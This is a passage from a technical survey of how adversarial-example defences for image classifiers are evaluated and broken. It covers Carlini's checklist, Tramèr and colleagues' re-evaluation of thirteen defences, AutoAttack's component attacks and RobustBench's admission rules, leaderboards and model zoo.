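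Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can pass every check and still be worthless. For example, black-box attacks that estimate gradients from a model's outputs do poorly against randomised models, so the first check in the table can miss masking in those models. Some of the strongest defences, including that of Madry and colleagues, do not meet every item on the checklist, and its first item is an instruction not to follow it mindlessly.

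Carlini and colleagues also call the guidance a living document. They keep its source text in a public repository, invite other researchers to contribute and can add them as authors. In the version of 18 February 2019, they describe the flaws most common at the time and predict that others will become more common. Authors can learn to satisfy a fixed checklist, just as they can learn to withstand a fixed attack.

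### Thirteen defences (2020)

A year later, Carlini and three other researchers tested whether evaluations had improved. Carlini recalls in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* that he expected the answer to be "undeniably". *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

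"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, chosen as clear examples of different ideas. Its attacks broke all thirteen, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. The researchers behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply to the first message.

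Tramèr and colleagues say that almost all of the thirteen papers included adaptive tests. But their case studies describe two papers with no such test and a third with no explicit one, so ten is a better count. The new finding is that the defences in those ten papers still failed, which shows that an adaptive test can be too weak.

Four of the defences, all tested on CIFAR-10, show the range of results:

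| Defence | How it works | Limit per colour value | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error Correcting Codes | Combines networks trained on different two-way splits of the classes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
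| Mixup Inference | Blends the input with random other images | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |

Ensemble Diversity's original evaluation used many attacks, but several were closely related and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original code. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three random starts per image. To break the remaining images, they added an attack that starts from a badly distorted image the model already gets wrong and moves back towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times brought accuracy to zero. The check for enough steps would have exposed much of this error before publication.

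The Error Correcting Codes paper contained one of the checklist's warning signs. It reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where a ten-class model can only guess and should score about 10%. The paper presented the drop in accuracy at higher limits as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed the unstable steps, chose a better loss and ran the attack several times against each possible wrong class.

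k-Winners Take All masks gradients on purpose. Since it keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, a minute change to the image can change which ones survive, and the model's output jumps. Gradients describe only the tiny flat areas between jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged them over 20,000 random points around the image to find the general direction. Like thermometer encoding, the defence had made adversarial training less effective than it is alone.

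Other authors had adapted an earlier attack without asking whether it suited their defence. One detector, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift too much. To handle the randomness, its inventors correctly combined PGD with EOT, and they reported a 71.4% detection rate at 8/255. But PGD's goal didn't suit this detector, because it pushes the model towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, which the detector also flags. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. When they added EOT, the detector caught none of the resulting images.

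Mixup Inference's inventors tested it by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting perturbations, most of which had not worked. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the defence's random blends at each step, which gave the attack a reliable direction. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the underlying adversarially trained model scored without the defence. They stopped there because the attack required so much computation, and they think further runs would lower accuracy more.

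Tramèr and colleagues selected the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results can't show what share of all published defences would fail. They claim only that the original tests did not support the published figures, not that the ideas have no merit. The breaks are still strong evidence, because anyone can check them.

Tramèr and colleagues beat all thirteen defences with existing techniques, carefully choosing the goal, method and settings of the attack for each one. No single attack would have beaten every defence, and the team concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack, from the same year, was nonetheless an attempt to test defences with one common procedure. Researchers have since done the same kind of retest on twelve defences for language models.

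### A register of claims: robust-ml.org

After each re-evaluation, the original paper stayed in print with its old figure. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to compare new defences with the corrected numbers. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, the figure to cite is 80%. Authors need to know about the later attack to do this, and Carlini and colleagues refer them to robust-ml.org.

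Robust ML describes its site as "a community-run reference for state-of-the-art adversarial example defenses". It also publishes a programming interface through which defence developers can define their model and state exactly which threat model they claim it withstands. Outside attackers can then test a precise claim, and readers can see whether a reported break stayed within the stated threat model.

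The register relies on volunteers to submit evaluations and runs no attack itself, which is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that every defence needs a tailored test. But the volunteers submit too few evaluations, and Croce and colleagues report that the site no longer gives a full picture of current defences.

Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one set out to retest published ones. The three re-evaluations together covered 32 methods over about three years. Each method needed its own analysis, and often someone first had to rebuild it from a written description. By the time Croce and colleagues wrote, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, though many did not propose defences.

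When nobody submits an evaluation, the register shows only the inventors' own figure. Readers cannot tell whether other researchers attacked the defence and failed or never tried.

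## AutoAttack, a standard attack for image classifiers (2020)

Tailoring an attack to a defence takes an expert's time, and few published defences had been tested this way by anyone but their own authors. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with every setting fixed in advance so that anyone could use it on a new defence. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack, which is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

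### Why PGD gave different answers

Anyone who runs PGD has to choose a step size and a loss, the quantity that the attack tries to raise. Croce and Hein measured how much these choices matter by running PGD with the same number of steps and restarts on dozens of defences. No single step size worked best on all of them. On a defence from ICCV 2019, a computer-vision conference, PGD left 17.0% accuracy with steps of *ε*/10 and only 4.4% with steps of 2*ε*. Smaller steps worked better on Ensemble Diversity, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, where steps of *ε*/4 left 6.0% accuracy and steps of 2*ε* left 17.2%.

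The choice of loss can matter even more. On one CIFAR-10 model, PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 78.9% for every step size tried. Accuracy fell to about 40% when PGD instead used the difference between class scores as its loss, as Carlini and Wagner had.

Running PGD for longer does not reliably strengthen the attack, because with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off early. Croce and Hein say that even authors who tried to follow the 2019 checklist could evaluate their defences poorly, because there was no procedure that worked without tuning for each defence.

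### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD) leaves the user one choice, the number of steps. It begins with large steps to explore the permitted images and shortens them when progress stalls. For an l-infinity limit, each step is:

$$z^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss, *η* is the step size, and *P* moves the image back inside the limit if it falls outside. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second takes three-quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum. The initial step size is 2*ε*, enough to take a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

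At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first phase is the longest. The algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

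The second condition detects a search that cycles without making progress. For example, a repeating pattern of three small rises and one large fall would always satisfy the 75% rule.

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps search only near their starting point. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run. With 1,000 steps, the first comes at step 220, and the loss rises more slowly at first than in a shorter run but ends up higher.

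Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity-bounded perturbations. APGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with the new loss described below. Most of the exceptions were defences that mask their gradients, against which PGD with very large steps is more effective because it works as a kind of random search.

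With cross-entropy, APGD lowered average accuracy to 54.0%, compared with 54.8% for the most successful version of PGD. With the new loss, the figures were 48.5% and 50.5%. The automatic step size therefore lowered average accuracy by only about one or two points, while changing the loss lowered APGD's average by more than five. The main benefit of the automatic step size is that two people who run APGD no longer get different results because they picked different step sizes.

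### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, *zᵢ* for each class and converts the logits into probabilities *pᵢ*. Cross-entropy is −log *p_y*, where *y* is the correct class, and its gradient is:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − *p_y*. If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, that sum is close to zero, so the whole gradient is too. For example, if the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, 1 − *p_y* is about 0.018. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the classifier's decisions or make it more robust, but it reduces 1 − *p_y* to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

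The attack needs only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic this would not stop it. But computers round very small numbers to zero. Multiplying the logits by ten once more brings the figure to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, far below what the usual number format can hold, so the gradient is rounded to zero and the attack has no sign to follow.

This had happened to the CIFAR-10 model with 78.9% accuracy. Almost every entry in its gradient was zero. Croce and Hein divided its logits by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged, and PGD with cross-entropy then worked much better.

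Carlini and Wagner's score difference does not vanish in this way, but it still depends on scale. In the example it goes from −4 to −40. Croce and Hein therefore divide the difference by another difference between logits. They call the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The subscripts (1) and (3) mark the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the loss is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10, to 100, 60 and 20, gives −40/80, which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either, because the number cancels in both differences. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and above 0 only when it is wrong.

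DLR was also a safer choice than the Carlini-Wagner loss in tests. The Carlini-Wagner loss was the weaker attack by up to 21 points, measured by the accuracy a model kept, while DLR was never weaker by more than 5.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class *t* at a time:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because, with the old one, the top of the fraction would be exactly minus the bottom when *t* is the class in third place, and the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did to the image. APGD runs this loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which is every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. The targeted form reduced accuracy further than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a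 hundred classes) and ImageNet, sometimes by more than 12 points.

### FAB and Square Attack

Both versions of APGD follow the gradient of a loss, so some defences could defeat both. Croce and Hein added two existing attacks that work differently.

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treat the classifier as if it were linear near the current image. The boundary between the correct class *c* and another class *l* is then flat, and its distance from the image is:

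$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_c|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_l - \nabla_x z_c\rVert_q}$$

The norm *q* depends on how the threat model measures the size of a change. FAB selects the class with the nearest boundary and finds two points on that boundary, one closest to the current image and one closest to the original. It moves to a weighted average of the two, or slightly past it, which keeps the search near the original. Once the classifier gets the image wrong, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and keeps looking for a smaller change. AutoAttack counts a success if the smallest change found is within the limit.

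FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so rescaling doesn't affect FAB either. But the original version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which is too slow for ImageNet's thousand classes, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version with the same nine target classes as APGD.

Square Attack needs no gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for a black-box attacker who sees the scores for each class. Under an l-infinity limit it works as follows:

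1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in a stripe by *ε* at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, set the change to +*ε* or −*ε* throughout the square.
3. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next class, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, until the classifier is wrong or the queries run out.

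With AutoAttack's settings, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image shrink from 29 pixels across to 4. The search uses only the classifier's scores, so making gradients useless does not hinder it, though a defence can still do so if its scores vary erratically.

### The order of the attacks and the standard version

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with DLR, targeted FAB and Square Attack. To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The fastest attack comes first and removes many images before the slower ones begin. The result is the worst case across the four attacks for each image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

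If all four attacks fail on an image, it has gone through 100 steps of the first attack, 900 steps each of the second and third (100 for each of nine classes) and 5,000 queries from Square Attack.

These are the settings of the standard version, which is normally what "AutoAttack" means when no version is named. Croce and Hein first used untargeted versions of DLR and FAB. They switched to the targeted ones in August 2020, according to the project's documentation as copied in *fra31/auto-attack*, an entry in the open-source software catalogue ecosyste.ms. AutoAttack scores from the first months of 2020 may therefore come from a different set of attacks. The documentation also describes a slower "plus" version, which adds untargeted attacks with five restarts, and a "rand" version for defences that use randomness.

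### The re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers, nearly all from recent leading conferences. They used each paper's trained models where they could get them, and otherwise retrained the models with that paper's code. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image.

AutoAttack found lower accuracy than originally claimed for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. The median drop, calculated from the published tables, was 3.9 points. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the claim. The original evaluation of that model used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, about nineteen times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack takes.

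The figures below give the robust accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models under each of the four attacks and under all four together, at a limit of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. A lower number means a stronger attack.

| Defence | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images (NeurIPS 2019) | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
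| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training (ICLR 2018) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training (ICCV 2019) | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-Winners Take All (ICLR 2020) | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Restricted hidden space (ICCV 2019) | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation (ICLR 2020) | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

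The last two defences in the table classified 28 and 26 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. The final row is for a retrained copy. The claimed accuracies also ranked the defences wrongly. Bilateral adversarial training had a claimed accuracy four points above that of the model trained with extra unlabelled images, but under AutoAttack it was more than 30 points below. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the one with the highest claimed accuracy, 68.7%, scored 36.45% and ranked 17th.

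Anyone who used just one of the four attacks would have badly overestimated the robustness of at least one model. FAB left the accuracy of k-Winners Take All at its clean level of 79.28%. APGD with cross-entropy left another model at 89.48% accuracy, while targeted APGD reduced it to zero. Targeted APGD was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. Combining the attacks helped even where several worked, because they broke different images. On bilateral adversarial training, all four together left accuracy two points lower than the best single attack did.

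Small drops deserve some caution because some papers based their claims on only part of the test set, but the large drops are too big for this to explain.

AutoAttack's figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and for most models nobody knows how close they are to the true value. One MNIST model allows a direct check because its developers trained it so that they could prove its robustness. They certified 93.32% of the test images as robust, and AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so AutoAttack's figure is at most 0.64 points too high.

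AutoAttack can also be compared with the leaderboards of the Madry challenges. It reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.04%, lower than the 44.71% of the best leaderboard entry in August 2018. It reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.50%, half a point higher than the best result the leaderboard eventually reached after years of attacks aimed at that one network. These are good results for an attack that nobody had tuned to either network.

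### Running cost

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, measured what each stage of AutoAttack adds. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and one graphics processor. Three of their four models were ordinary robust models, and the fourth masked its gradients. The table gives the running totals at 8/255 for one model of each kind:

| Attacks run so far | Success rate, ordinary model | Time | Success rate, masked model | Time |
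|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| with targeted APGD | 32.2% | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| with FAB | 32.2% | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| with Square Attack | 32.2% | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

At this rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take almost seven hours for the ordinary model and about 17 for the largest network in the study. Good defences also take the longest to test, because more of their images reach the slower stages. A developer can wait this long once for a finished model, but hardly after every change.

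On the ordinary model, FAB and Square Attack took more than three-quarters of the time and added no successful attacks. Melis and colleagues conclude that they aren't worth the time for models that don't mask gradients, but someone testing a new defence doesn't know in advance whether it masks them. On the masked model, Square Attack raised the success rate by 11 points, so a test without it would have overstated the model's robustness by that much.

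### Models outside its scope

The standard version of AutoAttack suits deterministic models with usable gradients. k-Winners Take All is deterministic, but its output has jumps that made both versions of APGD overestimate its robustness. Square Attack did better, lowering robust accuracy to about 20%. When Croce and Hein gave it twice as many queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack lowered it to 0.16% on the version of the defence they tested. AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% was therefore still far too high, though closer than the original claim of 52.4%.

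Randomised defences need a modified procedure. FAB stops at or just beyond the boundary between two classes, so a slightly different random choice by the defence is often enough to make the attack fail. Croce and Hein dropped FAB for these models, averaged APGD's gradients over 20 random choices at each step and made a similar change to Square Attack. Measured accuracy was lower than claimed in all nine of their tests and more than 10 points lower in seven, including one model that fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

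The "rand" version that users can download has only the two forms of APGD, without FAB or Square Attack, so its scores are not comparable with standard ones. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) test a network that starts from a random internal state and report 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the "rand" version. They cite results from the standard version only as context and run Square Attack separately. Since September 2021, the AutoAttack code has included checks that warn users when the standard version may be unsuitable.

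### Tuning to a known attack

AutoAttack is a static attack because it follows the same procedure for every defence, although it calculates its gradients on the model under test. Its code is public, so developers can tune a defence against it, just as they can with PGD. Developers of the defences in the 2020 re-evaluation could hardly have done this, because they had finished work before AutoAttack came out, so its success against those defences is weaker evidence about later ones. Croce and colleagues recognised this problem when they adopted AutoAttack for RobustBench, and they ask outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks to help offset it.

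Soon after AutoAttack's release, some papers probably began reporting its result as their claimed accuracy. In the project's own list of 44 CIFAR-10 models, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, seven models, all from 2020, have a claimed accuracy identical to AutoAttack's to the second decimal. Reporting AutoAttack's result put an end to inflated claims like the 71.22% in the same list for a model that kept 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. It also removed a warning sign, because when the claim and the independent test come from the same attack, their agreement is no evidence of how the defence would fare against a different one.

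Developers have had plenty of time to study the attack. The last code change that ecosyste.ms recorded was in May 2024, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

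## How RobustBench is organised (2020 to 2022)

In late 2020, Croce and colleagues described RobustBench as a fork of the score tables that Croce and Hein kept for AutoAttack, with the addition of a model zoo, results from outside attackers, and rules about which defences may enter. The rules exist because no fixed attack can test every kind of defence fairly. RobustBench later replaced the AutoAttack tables.

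### The three admission rules

A classifier can enter only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its gradients with respect to the input are, in general, not zero.
2. It always gives the same output for the same image.
3. It does not run an optimisation loop each time it classifies an image.

Thermometer encoding breaks the first rule, so the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack have no gradient to use. Square Attack would still run, but Croce and colleagues consider gradient-free attacks weaker than gradient-based ones. An expert could use BPDA instead, but would have to choose a suitable smooth approximation for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Excluding such defences probably loses little, because Croce and colleagues know of none that became competitive just by having zero gradients.

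The second rule excludes randomised defences. Attackers usually handle these with EOT, but Tramèr and colleagues found that EOT is not always enough. It is also unclear whether an altered image should count towards robust accuracy if the classifier gets it right in, for example, 60% of runs.

This rule has a bigger drawback, because randomness can bring real robustness. One well-known method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, with a proof that small changes to the image won't alter the result. RobustBench says that most defences which break its rules, apart from those with provable guarantees, merely obstruct gradient-based attacks. Provably robust models that meet all three rules can enter, but the leaderboard scores them by attack like any other model and doesn't report the proven lower bound.

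Defense-GAN breaks the third rule because it runs a search on every image before classifying it. An attacker would have to calculate gradients through the whole search, which takes a lot of computation or doesn't work. Testing such a defence usually requires a combination of hand-made loss functions. The rule also excludes newer defences that adjust themselves while in use. Croce and colleagues mentioned a standard test for these defences as a possible extension.

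The RobustBench paper admits that its eligibility rules could bias the leaderboard and discourage some lines of research, and promises to relax them if reliable standard tests appear. Until then, it prefers accurate scores for some defences to inflated scores for all. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore hard to interpret, because the defence may be ineligible or its inventors may never have submitted it.

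A model can meet all three rules without being robust. The late-2020 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 included four defences that met them but kept between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. These entries are useful because a reader who finds one of the original papers can look up how the defence did under a stronger attack.

### From submission to ranking

To enter a model, developers need a public paper about it (a preprint is enough) and a checkpoint, the file of trained parameters. They fill in a form in the project's public code repository. The project also supplies a function that runs AutoAttack on the model and writes the results to a standard record.

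Croce and colleagues give the record of a 2020 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter as an example. It lists the model's clean accuracy (85.34%), the robust accuracy claimed in the paper (58%) and the robust accuracy under AutoAttack (53.42%). It also lists the perturbation limit, the network's architecture, the conference, and whether the developers trained on extra data. The leaderboard highlights the use of extra data because training on it gives a model a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

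The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. Developers who don't want to publish their checkpoint can send it privately, and the model then appears on the leaderboard but not in the model zoo. A model can also appear temporarily without a checkpoint if its developers have run AutoAttack on it. The maintainers mark such a score "unverified" and may delete the entry if the checkpoint never arrives.

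An entry can change after it is listed. Anyone who finds an attack that lowers a model's accuracy below its AutoAttack score can submit the result on a second form. The leaderboard has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. The late-2020 version had a single column, with a note wherever the figure came from an attack other than AutoAttack.

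When Croce and colleagues described the two columns, the top entry had 66.58% in the first and 66.56% in the second, a difference of two images out of 10,000. Its developers had found the lower figure themselves by adding another attack to AutoAttack. The tables in the model zoo list the lower figure, so this extra testing slightly reduced the entry's listed score.

The scores in the first column are comparable because every model is tested with the same procedure, but they may be too high. The scores in the second column are closer to each model's true robustness, but they depend on how hard people have tried to break that model. If two models have the same best known accuracy and experts have spent weeks attacking only one of them, that one is probably more robust.

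Croce and colleagues also said they would replace AutoAttack as the standard if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beat it on many models with similar compute. They would then need the checkpoints of old entries to retest them, which is another good reason to collect checkpoints.

### Datasets and limits

RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table gives the perturbation limits and the number of leaderboard entries in 2021:

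| Dataset | Limit on each colour value | Entries | l2 limit | Entries | Entries for common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 63 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 14 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6 | None | 0 | 7 |

Half of the 127 entries were for one test, CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The last column covers image corruptions that can occur without an attacker, such as fog. The test applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and the score is the average accuracy over all of them. Averaging makes more sense here than for attacks, because nobody is choosing the corruption that lowers accuracy most.

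In May 2022 the maintainers added a second set of ImageNet corruptions, which uses each scene's geometry to make effects like fog and motion blur more realistic. Croce and colleagues hoped it would also show whether models had overfitted to the older set, but they still ranked models by the older set. In the same month they removed an unnecessary resizing step from the ImageNet corruption test, and the top two entries changed places.

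ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, too many to run AutoAttack on, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random and use them for every model. They also found that different versions of the same software could change a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of these images, so they now specify which versions to use.

ImageNet models may also shrink or crop the photographs to different sizes before classifying them. The same limit of 4/255 applies to the resized image whatever its size, so an attacker can change more values in models that use larger images. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacks "not fully comparable" and treat image size as one of the developer's design choices.

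AutoAttack's own randomness matters much less. Croce and colleagues ran it four times on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.018 points. A run took 1.6 to 15.1 hours on a single graphics processor. The procedure is therefore repeatable but not necessarily accurate, since an attack that fails on the same images every time also gives a steady score.

### The reliability flag

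k-Winners Take All meets all three admission rules, but AutoAttack's score of 18.50%, though well below the claimed 52.4%, was still far too high. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, which is one of the 2019 checklist's warning signs.

They then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.40%. In late 2020, Croce and colleagues still listed the defence at 18.50%, although Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack, which lowered accuracy even further on the version they tested, was already public.

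After this case the maintainers added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the gradient-based white-box attacks. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is more than 20 images that all of those attacks had missed. The leaderboard marks such a score as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers run further attacks and ask others to do the same. In 2021 k-Winners Take All was the only entry with this mark.

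The check adds almost no computation, because AutoAttack runs Square Attack anyway. It works only if Square Attack succeeds where the other attacks fail. A defence that obstructs all four attacks equally would not trigger the warning, so the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a score is right.

### The model zoo

Researchers can spend a long time getting someone else's published checkpoint to run, because small differences in the network's structure or in how it rescales the image can stop the checkpoint from working in their code. The model zoo removes this work. Users specify a model's name, the dataset and the threat model, and two lines of code download and load the model. In 2021 the zoo held more than 80 models, all included with their developers' permission. They took up about 24 gigabytes, which the maintainers could store for two dollars a month.

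The zoo makes it easier to test new attacks properly because researchers can use dozens of models instead of the usual two public defences. In their tutorial, Croce and colleagues show how to run a Foolbox attack on one of these models.

Researchers can also use the pooled models to study how robustness relates to other properties. Croce and colleagues did this mostly with CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks that change each colour value by no more than a set amount.

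**Calibration.** A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the images to which it gives 80% confidence. Croce and colleagues sorted predictions by confidence into 15 bins and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{15}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *n* is the number of images, *|Bₘ|* the number in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin. The error averaged 21% for the robust models and reached 70% for one of them, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. Nearly all the robust models were underconfident, meaning their accuracy was higher than their confidence.

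Dividing all of a model's logits by one well-chosen number removed most of the difference. This changes the model's confidence but not its decisions, so developers can do it after training without affecting robust accuracy. The robust models were still somewhat worse calibrated than the ordinary one, and Croce and colleagues suggest also addressing calibration during training.

**Distribution shift.** Models often do worse on images that differ from their training data. Croce and colleagues tested models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, and images of those classes from another source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to be more accurate on all three. The more robust models often had higher clean accuracy too, so this doesn't prove that robustness was the cause.

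Robust training helps with corruptions on average, but it can also make models much less accurate on particular ones. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary model and three robust models on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while the robust models got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The average would badly mislead someone who needs a classifier for foggy roads.

**Fairness across classes.** A model can be much more robust on some classes than on others. Models trained for the limit on each colour value were especially weak on deer, but those trained for the l2 limit were not. Croce and colleagues measured the spread as the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes divided by its average. This ratio generally fell as average robust accuracy rose, so they concluded that more robust models treat classes more equally.

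Part of that fall may simply reflect the rise in average robust accuracy. If the average rises from 45% to 60% while the standard deviation stays at 15 points, the ratio falls from 0.33 to 0.25, even though accuracy varies as much between classes as before. Comparing models with similar averages avoids this problem. Among models with about 57% robust accuracy, those trained with a method called MART had a noticeably wider spread between classes than the others, a difference that doesn't show in their overall scores.

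Croce and colleagues used the pooled models to study privacy, testing how well an outsider could tell whether an image had been in a model's training data. Some robust models leaked more of this information than an ordinary model, and others leaked less. The leakage depended mainly on how much better a model did on its training images than on new ones.

### Are changes of 8/255 too easy to detect?

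Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the benchmark's main test is unrealistic, because changes of 8/255 are so large that a simple detector could reject the altered images before they did any harm. They also argue that results on CIFAR-10's tiny images do not carry over to larger ones.

Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns and measures the strength of each. A standard classification method then learns to use these strengths to tell altered images from ordinary ones. One version uses only the image, and another also uses the inner layers of the network under attack. The attacks targeted a network with ordinary training and no defence of its own.

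The table shows how often an attack fooled the network and also escaped the detector that sees only the image, using a method called a random forest:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

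AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every image but hardly ever escaped detection. The last two attacks escaped detection about half the time, roughly as often as if the detector were guessing. Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack was still easier to detect than these two when they lowered its perturbation limit.

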